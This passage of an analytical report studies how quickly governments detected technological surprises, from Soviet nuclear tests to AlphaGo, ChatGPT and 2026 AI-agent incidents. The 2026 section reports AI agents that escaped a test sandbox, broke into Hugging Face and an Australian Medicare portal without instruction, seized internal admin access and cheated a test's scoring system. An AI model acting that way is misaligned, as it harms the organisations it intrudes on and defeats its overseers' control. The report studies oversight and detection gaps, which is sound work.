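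Little of this was secret. 김 and colleagues point out that the search method dated from the mid-2000s and that Facebook already used similar networks to recognize faces. They thought few organizations had the computing power to put the idea into practice. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips.

According to Wikipedia, DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when the journal Nature published its paper. The delay of nearly four months was much longer than the three weeks the United States took to recognize the first Soviet nuclear test. DeepMind wrote in the paper that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

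Even then, the result of the next match was hard to predict. Fan Hui ranked far below Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion, and had won two of five informal games against AlphaGo. The World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) reported that Lee said he was confident of winning "at least this time". He lost four games to one between 9 and 15 March. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player, in all three games.

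AlphaGo's win came more than eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed. But no government had planned its defence or its economy around when a computer would win at Go. The result mattered to officials only as evidence of how fast machine learning, in which programs learn from examples, was improving.

### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, President Park Geun-hye met AI experts. The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* calls the meeting "hastily-arranged". Park described AlphaGo as a wake-up call and said she would chair a new council to reform research policy. The same day, her government promised to spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on AI by 2020. It also backed a private research centre that six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, had agreed to join.

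Most of that money was not new. 이, a researcher at a government institute for science planning, projected in a paper on research priorities (*지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*) that existing programmes would spend about 744 billion won on AI between 2016 and 2020. That left about 260 billion won of extra funding. Applicants competed fiercely for the money, and some were relabelling existing projects as AI.

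The economist Park Dae-keun told the NZ Herald that the government had paid little attention to AI before the match. But *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안* (오, 윤 and colleagues, 2015), a study of Korea's competitiveness in AI, reached the national science advisory council's office in December 2015, before AlphaGo was public. The science ministry also funded the February paper on AlphaGo. Six companies are unlikely to have agreed on a joint research centre in two days, so part of the March package was probably already in preparation.

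The 2016 budget is better evidence of what officials had missed. Of the 135 billion won that 이 counted as AI research, only 2.9 billion, or 2 per cent, went to machine learning, the approach behind AlphaGo. Brain science and engineering received 47.6 billion, or 35 per cent. The government knew that AI mattered but spent mostly on other branches of it. Experts surveyed for the same paper ranked machine learning first among the core techniques, though they answered after the match and might have ranked it lower a year earlier.

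### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, argues in an excerpt from his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AlphaGo's victories were China's "Sputnik moment" for AI. By his account, more than 280 million Chinese people watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol, and China "plunged into an artificial-intelligence fever" overnight. Less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese government issued a national plan for AI.

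The plan set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and called for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) calculates that the 2020 target meant tenfold growth in three years. The plan also stated that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and advanced chips.

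Others made the comparison before Lee did. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) credited it to the New York Times in the week the plan came out. Ding traces it to two professors who had advised on the plan and said AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately. As advisers, they were better placed than an investor to know why the government acted.

China had several earlier plans, however.

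| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The "Internet Plus" initiative begins, with AI as one of its areas |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three government bodies issue a robotics plan that includes AI |
| May 2016 | Four government bodies issue a three-year AI plan |
| Later in 2016 | A five-year plan for new industries ranks AI sixth of 69 tasks |
| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes a national megaproject, with substantial funding |
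| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council, China's cabinet, releases the national AI plan |

The Ke Jie match came too late to have started China's push into AI. AI had become a megaproject three months before he played, and the State Council finished its AI plan on 8 July 2017, only six weeks after his last game. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote at the time that Chinese officials probably already knew AI was a priority, since ministries, provinces and large cities had policies for it.

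The Lee Sedol match is harder to rule out as a cause, because most of the plans came after it and only the 2015 initiative is clearly earlier. But work on the May 2016 plan had probably begun before the match, since four government bodies are unlikely to have drafted and agreed on a three-year plan within two months. The match may still have changed how much the government wanted to spend.

Other factors also influenced China in those months. The White House published two reports on AI strategy in October 2016, and Ding finds evidence that China used American strategy as a reference for its own. Chinese companies were also investing heavily, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* argues that the government was following a private-sector boom already well under way. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority for the government and sped up planning that had already begun.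 The same is roughly true of Sputnik, since Eisenhower's government already had a satellite programme and expected a Soviet launch. Lee concedes that the excitement in China did not quite rival America's reaction in 1957.

### What was public before ChatGPT

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's size to its prediction error. They found that

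error ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.076

as long as the training data and computing power were not the bottleneck. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has an error about 16 per cent lower (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84). The pattern held over several orders of magnitude, so readers had reason to expect that larger models would be better.

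The GPT-3 paper followed that May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as OpenAI's previous model. People who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-3 also added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version with 13 billion parameters was right only about half the time. The scaling formula predicted that the larger model's error would be only about 18 per cent lower. An official could therefore have used the scaling laws to predict steady improvement, but not which practical skills would come with it.

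Officials could also have tried the technology themselves. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 to selected customers in June 2020, and by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using it. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for most countries in November 2021, and in January 2022 it switched the default to versions trained to follow instructions. ChatGPT was a model from the same family, fine-tuned for dialogue and offered free to anyone through a simple web page.

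So most of ChatGPT's capability was already on sale before its release, and its popularity was the larger surprise. OpenAI called the release a research preview, and members of the team later said they had not expected it to become so popular. A government office reading their papers could hardly have predicted that popularity if the people who built ChatGPT could not.

Langan Riekhof and Lin count large language models among the technologies that spread quickly enough to change how people live and work. By comparison, they note, most American homes did not have electric light until almost 70 years after Edison developed his bulb. Anyone with an internet connection can start using a new chatbot the day it is released.

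### The first official reactions

Officials could read about ChatGPT in the newspapers within days, so the event lag was close to zero. Public responses took longer.

| Government | Early public reaction | Days after release | Early official measure | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 January 2023: Congressman Ted Lieu introduces a resolution on AI written by ChatGPT | 57 | 11 April: the Commerce Department asks for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable | 132 |
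| European Union | 3 February: Commissioner Thierry Breton says ChatGPT shows the need for rules | 65 | 31 March: Italy's data protection authority announces a temporary block | 121 |
| China | 24 February: science minister Wang Zhigang discusses ChatGPT at a press conference | 86 | 11 April: the internet regulator publishes draft rules on generative AI | 132 |
| United Kingdom | 29 March: a government white paper on AI discusses large language models | 119 | 24 April: the government announces £100 million for a taskforce on such models | 145 |

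The statements are better evidence of what officials wanted to do next than of what they had expected. Wang acknowledged that Chinese developers still had work to do to match OpenAI's results. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, complained about slow legislation rather than a lack of warning, saying that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should act sooner on AI.

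Draft laws are better evidence because they show what a government was planning for. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no specific rules for a model with many possible uses. That gap is fairly clear evidence that officials had overlooked published research.

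But some European officials noticed general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT. A draft circulated among the member states in November 2021 added an article on it. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the states agreed a common position that included duties for general-purpose systems. They had negotiated that position over the preceding months, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted those duties.

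China had also acted early. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text and images, are dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. Some officials in both places had therefore anticipated that computers would generate convincing text. After millions of people began using ChatGPT, China drafted separate rules for generative AI, and in June 2023 the European Parliament called for stricter duties on the makers of large models.

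The Option Space explains such changes with the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that major policy changes become possible when a problem is hard to deny, a workable solution is ready and the politics are favourable. The GPT-3 paper met none of these conditions for most politicians. ChatGPT made the problem obvious, and advocates who already had proposals used the opening. The post links this opening to the changes to the AI Act and to the new AI safety institutes in several countries. But it also notes that the AI risk summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

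### Public sensation or failure of warning?

One could object that AlphaGo and ChatGPT don't belong with the Soviet bomb or Iraq's calutrons, because nobody was hiding anything, no rival gained a weapon overnight, and public amazement doesn't always mean a government has failed. The objection is largely right for AlphaGo, which contradicted experts' forecasts about a game when the South Korean and Chinese governments were already studying AI. The strongest evidence that either government failed is South Korea's tiny budget for machine learning, which reflected poor priorities rather than a missed warning.

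The objection is weaker for ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 proposal was a plan, and general-purpose models contradicted it. The evidence was published, and checking it required only a subscription and someone who knew what to ask the model. The failure was therefore in analysis, not collection. It was also partial, because officials working on the same law closed the gap before the public took any interest.

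An official in 2020 could not easily have picked out GPT-3, because researchers publish thousands of AI papers a year and many promising results lead nowhere. But GPT-3 attracted wide press coverage that summer, and an official could test it directly, unlike a suspected Soviet missile site. A fairer criticism is that few governments had staff whose job was to run such tests and report what the models could do. DeepSeek R1 exposed the same gap between officials and researchers in January 2025.

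Langan Riekhof and Lin write that faulting poor warning also lets policymakers deflect blame for their own inaction. A perfect forecast of ChatGPT's popularity would not have settled whether to regulate it, and EU lawmakers took until 2024 to finish the AI Act.

Some advances were not visible to the public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. It announced GPT-4 only in March 2023 and withheld the model's size and details of its training. Officials reacting to ChatGPT could not have discovered that its successor already existed by reading papers and testing products. Those methods also could not have revealed what AI agents were doing when they broke into outside systems in 2026.

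## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into systems belonging to the Australian government and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended either break-in. The dates in these cases show who first noticed the unexpected behaviour and how long it was before a government found out.

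### Hugging Face and the unknown attacker

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents got onto the public internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

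Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly. It used a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the attack, according to SecurityBrief UK. The blogger Dubach writes that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know whose system it was. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

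OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the name itself, but the two companies made the connection within a day of comparing their records.

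On 21 July, OpenAI publicly attributed the attack on Hugging Face to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Earlier signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to notice that its agents were out of control.

- Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission.
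- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and found the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after a second alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, reported a flaw to its manufacturer the next day, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

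Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on warning signs before the breach. The first came 55 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

The alert of 27 June was weak evidence at the time that anything had gone wrong, because a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking. But the test did not call for agents to reach the internet or take over OpenAI's own systems, and by 5 July OpenAI already had information showing that the test no longer explained what the agents were doing. The managers responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. Staff treated the problem as a software flaw to repair and did not ask why the agents kept looking for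 flaws.

Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research. OpenAI could redact their report, but they write that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

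According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as relevant. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring system worked. A review that starts on 7 July can help explain the attack but leaves out the three earlier signs.

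### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent copied unpublished statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

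The Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent hacked one of its health portals. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. In November his government published a rapid review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

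OpenAI had recorded the Medicare portal break-in by 12 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company found it while reviewing billions of training and test runs, a search it began because of the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not caught its intruder, the Medicare break-in might have stayed hidden for much longer.

The company then took another 29 days to tell Australia. On 10 September it emailed a public Services Australia inbox for reporting security flaws. The company has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

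| Step | Hugging Face | Days after break-in | Medicare portal | Days after break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 0 | 19 June | 0 |
| Somebody notices | By 13 July (Hugging Face) | 2 | By 12 August (OpenAI) | 54 |
| OpenAI knows that its agents did it | 20 July | 9 | By 12 August | 54 |
| A government receives a report | By 16 July, with the attacker unknown | 5 | 10 September | 83 |
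| The public learns of it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 and 10 | 24 September | 97 |

Albanese said OpenAI took 84 days to send the email, a figure repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count runs from 18 June, the American date of the break-in, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. With both dates in the same time zone, the delay was 83 days.

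### Nine days inside the Australian government

Documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They spent the next working days confirming the flaw, and on 15 September they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The event lag was 88 days, counting to the day Services Australia confirmed the flaw.

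The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up that year, both heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. An aide to the minister responsible for Services Australia had asked whether anyone had told the institute, noting that "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief replied that nobody had, because his staff had concentrated on verifying and repairing the flaw.

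OpenAI and Services Australia had treated the incident as an ordinary security problem. OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability", although it mentioned that one of its models had found it. Services Australia rated the impact as low, which was reasonable because the portal held statistics and not patient files. But an AI agent had broken into a government system without being told to, which mattered more than the files it copied. Because OpenAI reported the incident as a vulnerability, the report went first to people whose job was to fix software.

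The documents also show that Australian agencies were in contact with OpenAI earlier than the Guardian had reported. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September, and Services Australia held several discussions with the company on 19 September. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported in September that Services Australia had first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. That date probably refers to a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, which the directorate had arranged for that day.

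The public did not learn of the Medicare breach until 24 September. OpenAI had published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September, but the Medicare breach was not among them. Under its reporting rules, OpenAI discloses incidents that affect other organizations more slowly, according to Tom's Hardware. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

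### When the developer decides whom to tell

The other companies' incidents also took months to become public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The first incident had happened at least 91 days earlier. Google confirmed an incident from May around 19 September, after press reports and at least 111 days after it happened. These are delays before public disclosure, and each company must have known about its incident earlier and could have told a government privately.

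No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell Australia about such incidents. Both companies told the Australian parliament in October that they could decide whether to report them and that they would welcome laws requiring them to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the same inquiry that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now watched models in real time during tests, which had let it inform the state of New South Wales of another unauthorized access within 48 hours. The Medicare case took 29 days, although the 48 hours may have started when OpenAI noticed the access rather than when the agent got in. Infobae also reports evidence from Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, that his company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records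 after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases at Australian sites. Both statements rest on the companies' own records.

Albanese said in November that reporting would become mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations he accepted only call for officials to consider such a rule, and that the published review creates no new duty. His government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

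### When a government runs the test

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, itself observed unexpected behaviour during runs on 25–28 July and reported it about a week later. The British government's event lag was at most a few days, because its own staff were running the models and could examine the records. In the Medicare case, the evidence was in OpenAI's records for 54 days before anyone at the company found it, and another 29 days passed before anyone told Australia.

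However, governments can directly test only the models they have access to, and an internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls that model a research prototype that it never intended to release. The Medicare agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards on public models. A government that tested every OpenAI model shortly before its release could have missed both. It would have needed access to models still in development, or to the developer's monitoring records, to learn about them before the break-ins.

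### What an incident shows about capability

These dates show how quickly people detected incidents, not how quickly they detected a sudden jump in what AI can do. An incident requires ability, opportunity and a reason to misbehave. OpenAI blames the Hugging Face attack partly on impossible tasks in the test and on messages that led agents away from their goal. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. The same model can therefore cause many incidents or very few, depending on how a company runs it. A rise in incidents could mean that models have improved, or that companies are running more of them with weaker controls.

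The Hugging Face attack did show outsiders that OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents found previously unknown flaws and worked together to break into the company's live systems. OpenAI describes the unreleased model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who judged progress by model size would have had little reason to expect the difference. But OpenAI was running the test because it already thought its models might be capable of dangerous hacking. Officials learned some of what the model could do because it escaped its test environment, and they would have had no incident to learn from if an equally capable model had stayed contained.

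The cases with known dates are also an incomplete sample. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log them systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation. No count includes intrusions that nobody has noticed yet, so the delays measured so far probably understate how long detection takes.

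## How long detection took, and which methods worked

In the cases from 1939 to 2026, governments took from about two hours to about 17 years to recognize what had happened. In the table, a dash means an entry does not apply, and a question mark means the accounts give no firm date. "Too late" means forecasters expected the capability later than it came.

| Case | Start | Event | First signal | Recognition by a government | Leaders told | Public told | Decisive method | Programme lag | Event lag | Forecast error |
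|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium work | By Sept 1939 | – | By Aug 1939 | April 1940 | Oct 1939, as a suspicion | ? | Scientists' reports | About 7 months | – | Some feared a bomb by 1942–43; none came |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1942–43 or 1945 | 29 Aug 1949 | 3 Sept | 19 Sept | 20 or 21 Sept | 23 Sept | Air sampling | 6 months to 3 years | 21 days | Almost 4 years too late |
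| Soviet ICBM | ? | 21 Aug 1957 | ? | 18 Sept | ? | 26 Aug, by Moscow | Unclear | ? | 28 days | Number of missiles far too high |
| Sputnik | Announced 1955 | 4 Oct 1957 | Same day | Same day | By 5 Oct | Same day | Soviet announcement | – | Under a day | None in the 1957 estimate |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1972 | – | Before 1979 | Oct 1989 | By May 1990 | 1992, by Russian admission | Defector | 17 years (disputed) | – | ? |
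| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak | – | 2 April 1979 | By Oct 1979 | March 1980 | ? | Early 1980 | Émigré reports, then old images and intercepts | – | 11 months | – |
| Double flash | ? | 22 Sept 1979 | Same day | Disputed | Same day | 25 Oct | None | ? | None can be given | – |
| Iraq's calutrons | 1982 | – | Purchases in the 1980s | May–June 1991 | ? | Summer 1991 | Defector, then inspectors | 9 years (disputed) | – | War stopped the programme first |
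| India's first 1998 test | ? | 11 May 1998 | Within minutes | Same day | ? | Same day | Announcement and seismometers | – | Under a day | Officials expected no test soon |
| North Korea's first test | ? | 9 Oct 2006 | Within minutes | About 2 hours | ? | Same day | Seismometers | – | About 2 hours | ? |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000–01 | – | ? | By Aug 2002 (disputed) | ? | Aug 2002 | Exile group | 2 years at most | – | – |
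| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | – | ? | Spring 2007 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | Photographs from inside | About 6 years | – | – |
| North Korea's enrichment hall | About April 2009 | – | ? | Nov 2010 | Nov 2010 | Nov 2010 | Shown by its owner | About 19 months | – | – |
| AlphaGo | ? | Oct 2015 | Jan 2016 | Jan 2016 | ? | 27 Jan 2016 | Publication | – | Nearly 4 months | Over 8 years too late (a programmer's guess) |
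| ChatGPT | ? | 30 Nov 2022 | Same day | Within days | ? | Same day | Product release | – | Days | ? |
| Hugging Face break-in | – | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | By 16 July | ? | 16 July | The victim's security alerts | – | 5 days at most | – |
| Medicare portal break-in | – | 19 June 2026 | By 12 Aug | 15 Sept | 19 Sept | 24 Sept | OpenAI's search of its records | – | 88 days | – |

Governments recognized an event quickly when they knew what signal to expect and had a sensor running, or when the people responsible announced it. North Korea could not stop its nuclear tests from shaking the ground, and seismometers were already recording. The two AI break-ins of 2026 differed similarly. Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems and noticed within two days, while OpenAI did not find the Medicare intrusion in its records until it went looking.

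Fast detection did not always lead to agreement about what had happened. The Vela satellite recorded the double flash immediately, but experts still disagreed about its cause 40 years later.

Hidden programmes mostly took years to find. A plant gives off weaker signals than an explosion, and its owner can disguise them. The forecasts put the Soviet bomb too late and the number of Soviet missiles too high. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, analysts of Soviet forces overestimated the missiles partly because they hedged towards the worst plausible case. They thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money.

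### Natanz, Al Kibar and Yongbyon

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group told a press conference in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to be a centrifuge plant. Construction had begun only a year or two earlier. Western agencies may already have known about the site, so August 2002 is only the latest possible date of detection.

Syria built a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, inside a plain square building that hid the reactor's shape from satellites. Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building and shared them with the United States in spring 2007, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that September. American officials published the evidence in April 2008 and dated the start of construction to 2001. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

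North Korea itself revealed its enrichment hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in November 2010, when it showed about 2,000 centrifuges to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. His hosts said they had started building the hall in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. Nineteen months is too short a time to learn to build 2,000 centrifuges, so the programme must have been considerably older. American officials had suspected it for years, and had accused North Korea of working on enrichment in 2002, but they had not found this plant.

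### Ranking the methods

Remote sensors detected tests and other sudden events fastest, and physical sampling gave the best proof of them. The methods ranked differently for the five hidden programmes in the table (the Soviet biological weapons, Iraq's calutrons, Natanz, Al Kibar and the North Korean hall).

1. Human sources come first. A defector, an exile group or photographs from inside exposed four of the five. Nobody can schedule a defector, though, and in the Soviet case the first one with a full enough view came after 17 years.
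2. On-site inspection confirmed the Iraqi defector's account within weeks. Without a tip, inspectors did badly, because they went only where the host country told them to go.
3. Voluntary disclosure exposed the North Korean hall and, in 1993, South Africa's dismantled bombs. It can be very informative, but the owner chooses when to make it.
4. Imagery was good at finding and counting things that analysts already knew how to recognize, such as missile sites. It was poor at showing what went on inside a building.
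5. Procurement records contained good clues to the Soviet bomb and the Iraqi calutrons, and analysts drew the wrong conclusion from the first and never put the second together.
6. Open publications exposed none of the five, although they were the best source on AlphaGo and GPT-3.

With only five programmes, one more case could change the order of the middle entries. The methods also depended on one another. In August 1977, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned President Carter that Soviet satellites had detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. According to the Wilson Center (2013), the United States quickly sent its own satellites to photograph the site, and analysts later agreed that South Africa had built it for nuclear testing. Imagery succeeded here, but the United States knew where to point its satellites because of the Soviet warning.

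A larger sample gives some support to the low rank of procurement records. Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist, compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that assessments were typically less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports, although he had expected supply chains to be easy to track. British and American intelligence underestimated Pakistan's progress even though they had watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from early in his career as an importer of nuclear equipment.

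Bollfrass also found that stricter IAEA inspections were associated with better intelligence assessments, even where inspectors checked only declared sites. He thinks the inspectors' presence makes secret work harder to hide. Countries that accept strict inspections may also have less to hide, which would produce the same pattern.

### What larger samples add

Bollfrass calculates that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and continental European ones about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. Assessments of large and complex programmes were less accurate than those of small ones. A programme's size did little to help detection if few employees knew the purpose of the work, as in Biopreparat.

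His result seems to conflict with the many American predictions in the 1950s that nuclear weapons would spread widely. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined those predictions using 199 testable American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries were seeking or would seek nuclear weapons. An assessment counted as correct if analysts gave odds above 50 per cent to something that happened, or below 50 per cent to something that did not. Close to 80 per cent were correct. The share rose from 39 per cent in 1957 to 92 per cent in 1960, and stayed above 80 per cent in the later years for which the paper's online appendix gives figures.

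The accuracy figures in the appendix are enough to work out a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each period.

| Period | Correct warnings, where the country did seek weapons | False warnings, where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 of 18 (78%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| 1960–66 | 43 of 56 (77%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |

Warnings that a country wanted the bomb became more reliable in the 1960s because analysts raised fewer false alarms, although they got no better at spotting the countries that did want it. In 1957–58 they issued warnings about 78% of the countries that wanted the bomb and 72% of those that did not. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so a warning was almost no evidence that a country wanted the bomb. In the 1960s the ratio was almost 10.

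*Learning to Predict Proliferation* attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. The improvement was concentrated in forecasts about countries that the agencies had named as intelligence targets in 1958. The average squared error of the stated probabilities for these countries (the Brier score, on which a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25) fell from 0.520 to 0.065. Accuracy on the other countries rose much less. This suggests that directing collection at a question helps, though forecasts about the targets also had the most room to improve. Better satellites are an unlikely explanation, because many of the improvements came in forecasts about the European allies and Japan, which the Corona satellites did not concentrate on.

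Both studies measure the accuracy of judgements rather than how long a programme stayed hidden, and they cover different kinds of judgement. Analysts in the 1950s were too suspicious about intentions, as when they predicted that Sweden or Italy would want a bomb. The underestimates Bollfrass found concern how far a country had progressed. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* adds that agencies did not habitually exaggerate the risk of proliferation unless they expected an arms race.

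*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear inspections. Seven countries without recognized nuclear weapons pursued them while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The older inspection system caught one of them, North Korea, when the first inspections there revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The system missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, research in Yugoslavia and foreign purchases by South Korea. That is a poor detection rate, but the system was not designed to find secret facilities.

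Baker knows of no major failure in countries that also accept the Additional Protocol, the stronger agreement of 1997. But the protocol has had only one known test, in Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspected sites, at least some of them after tips from governments, and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. It is unclear how long that activity had gone unnoticed. One detection is also weak evidence that the system is reliable, because a system with only a 50 per cent chance of catching each violator would have an even chance of catching the first.

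The IAEA is slow to rule out hidden nuclear work even in ordinary cases. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol.

A proper study of detection times would need a list of secret plants and the dates when outsiders found them. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* covers 253 plants, with their construction and operating dates, and marks those that countries may have built in secret. Its description lists no discovery dates, and without them nobody can calculate how the chance of detection grows with a plant's age.

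*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) does offer a formula for the chance of detection:

chance of detection = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4 × RAI))

RAI is an index of the technological gap between detection and concealment. The paper bases the factor of 0.4 on the IAEA's target of about 90 per cent for detecting diversions of significant amounts of nuclear material, not on past discoveries. Detecting diversions is a different task from finding an unknown plant. The formula reaches 90 per cent only when the index is about 5.5. When the index is 0.5, the formula gives 55 per cent, but the paper puts the chance at 50. The formula does not include a programme's size or age, so it cannot replace the missing data.

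### Why the lags are uncertain

Programmes that nobody has discovered are missing from every list, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose that outsiders find hidden programmes at a constant rate, after ten years on average, and that new programmes start evenly over a 20-year period. At the end of the 20 years, outsiders will have found about 57 per cent of them, after an average of 4.8 years. This is less than half the true average because the programmes that take longest to find are still secret.

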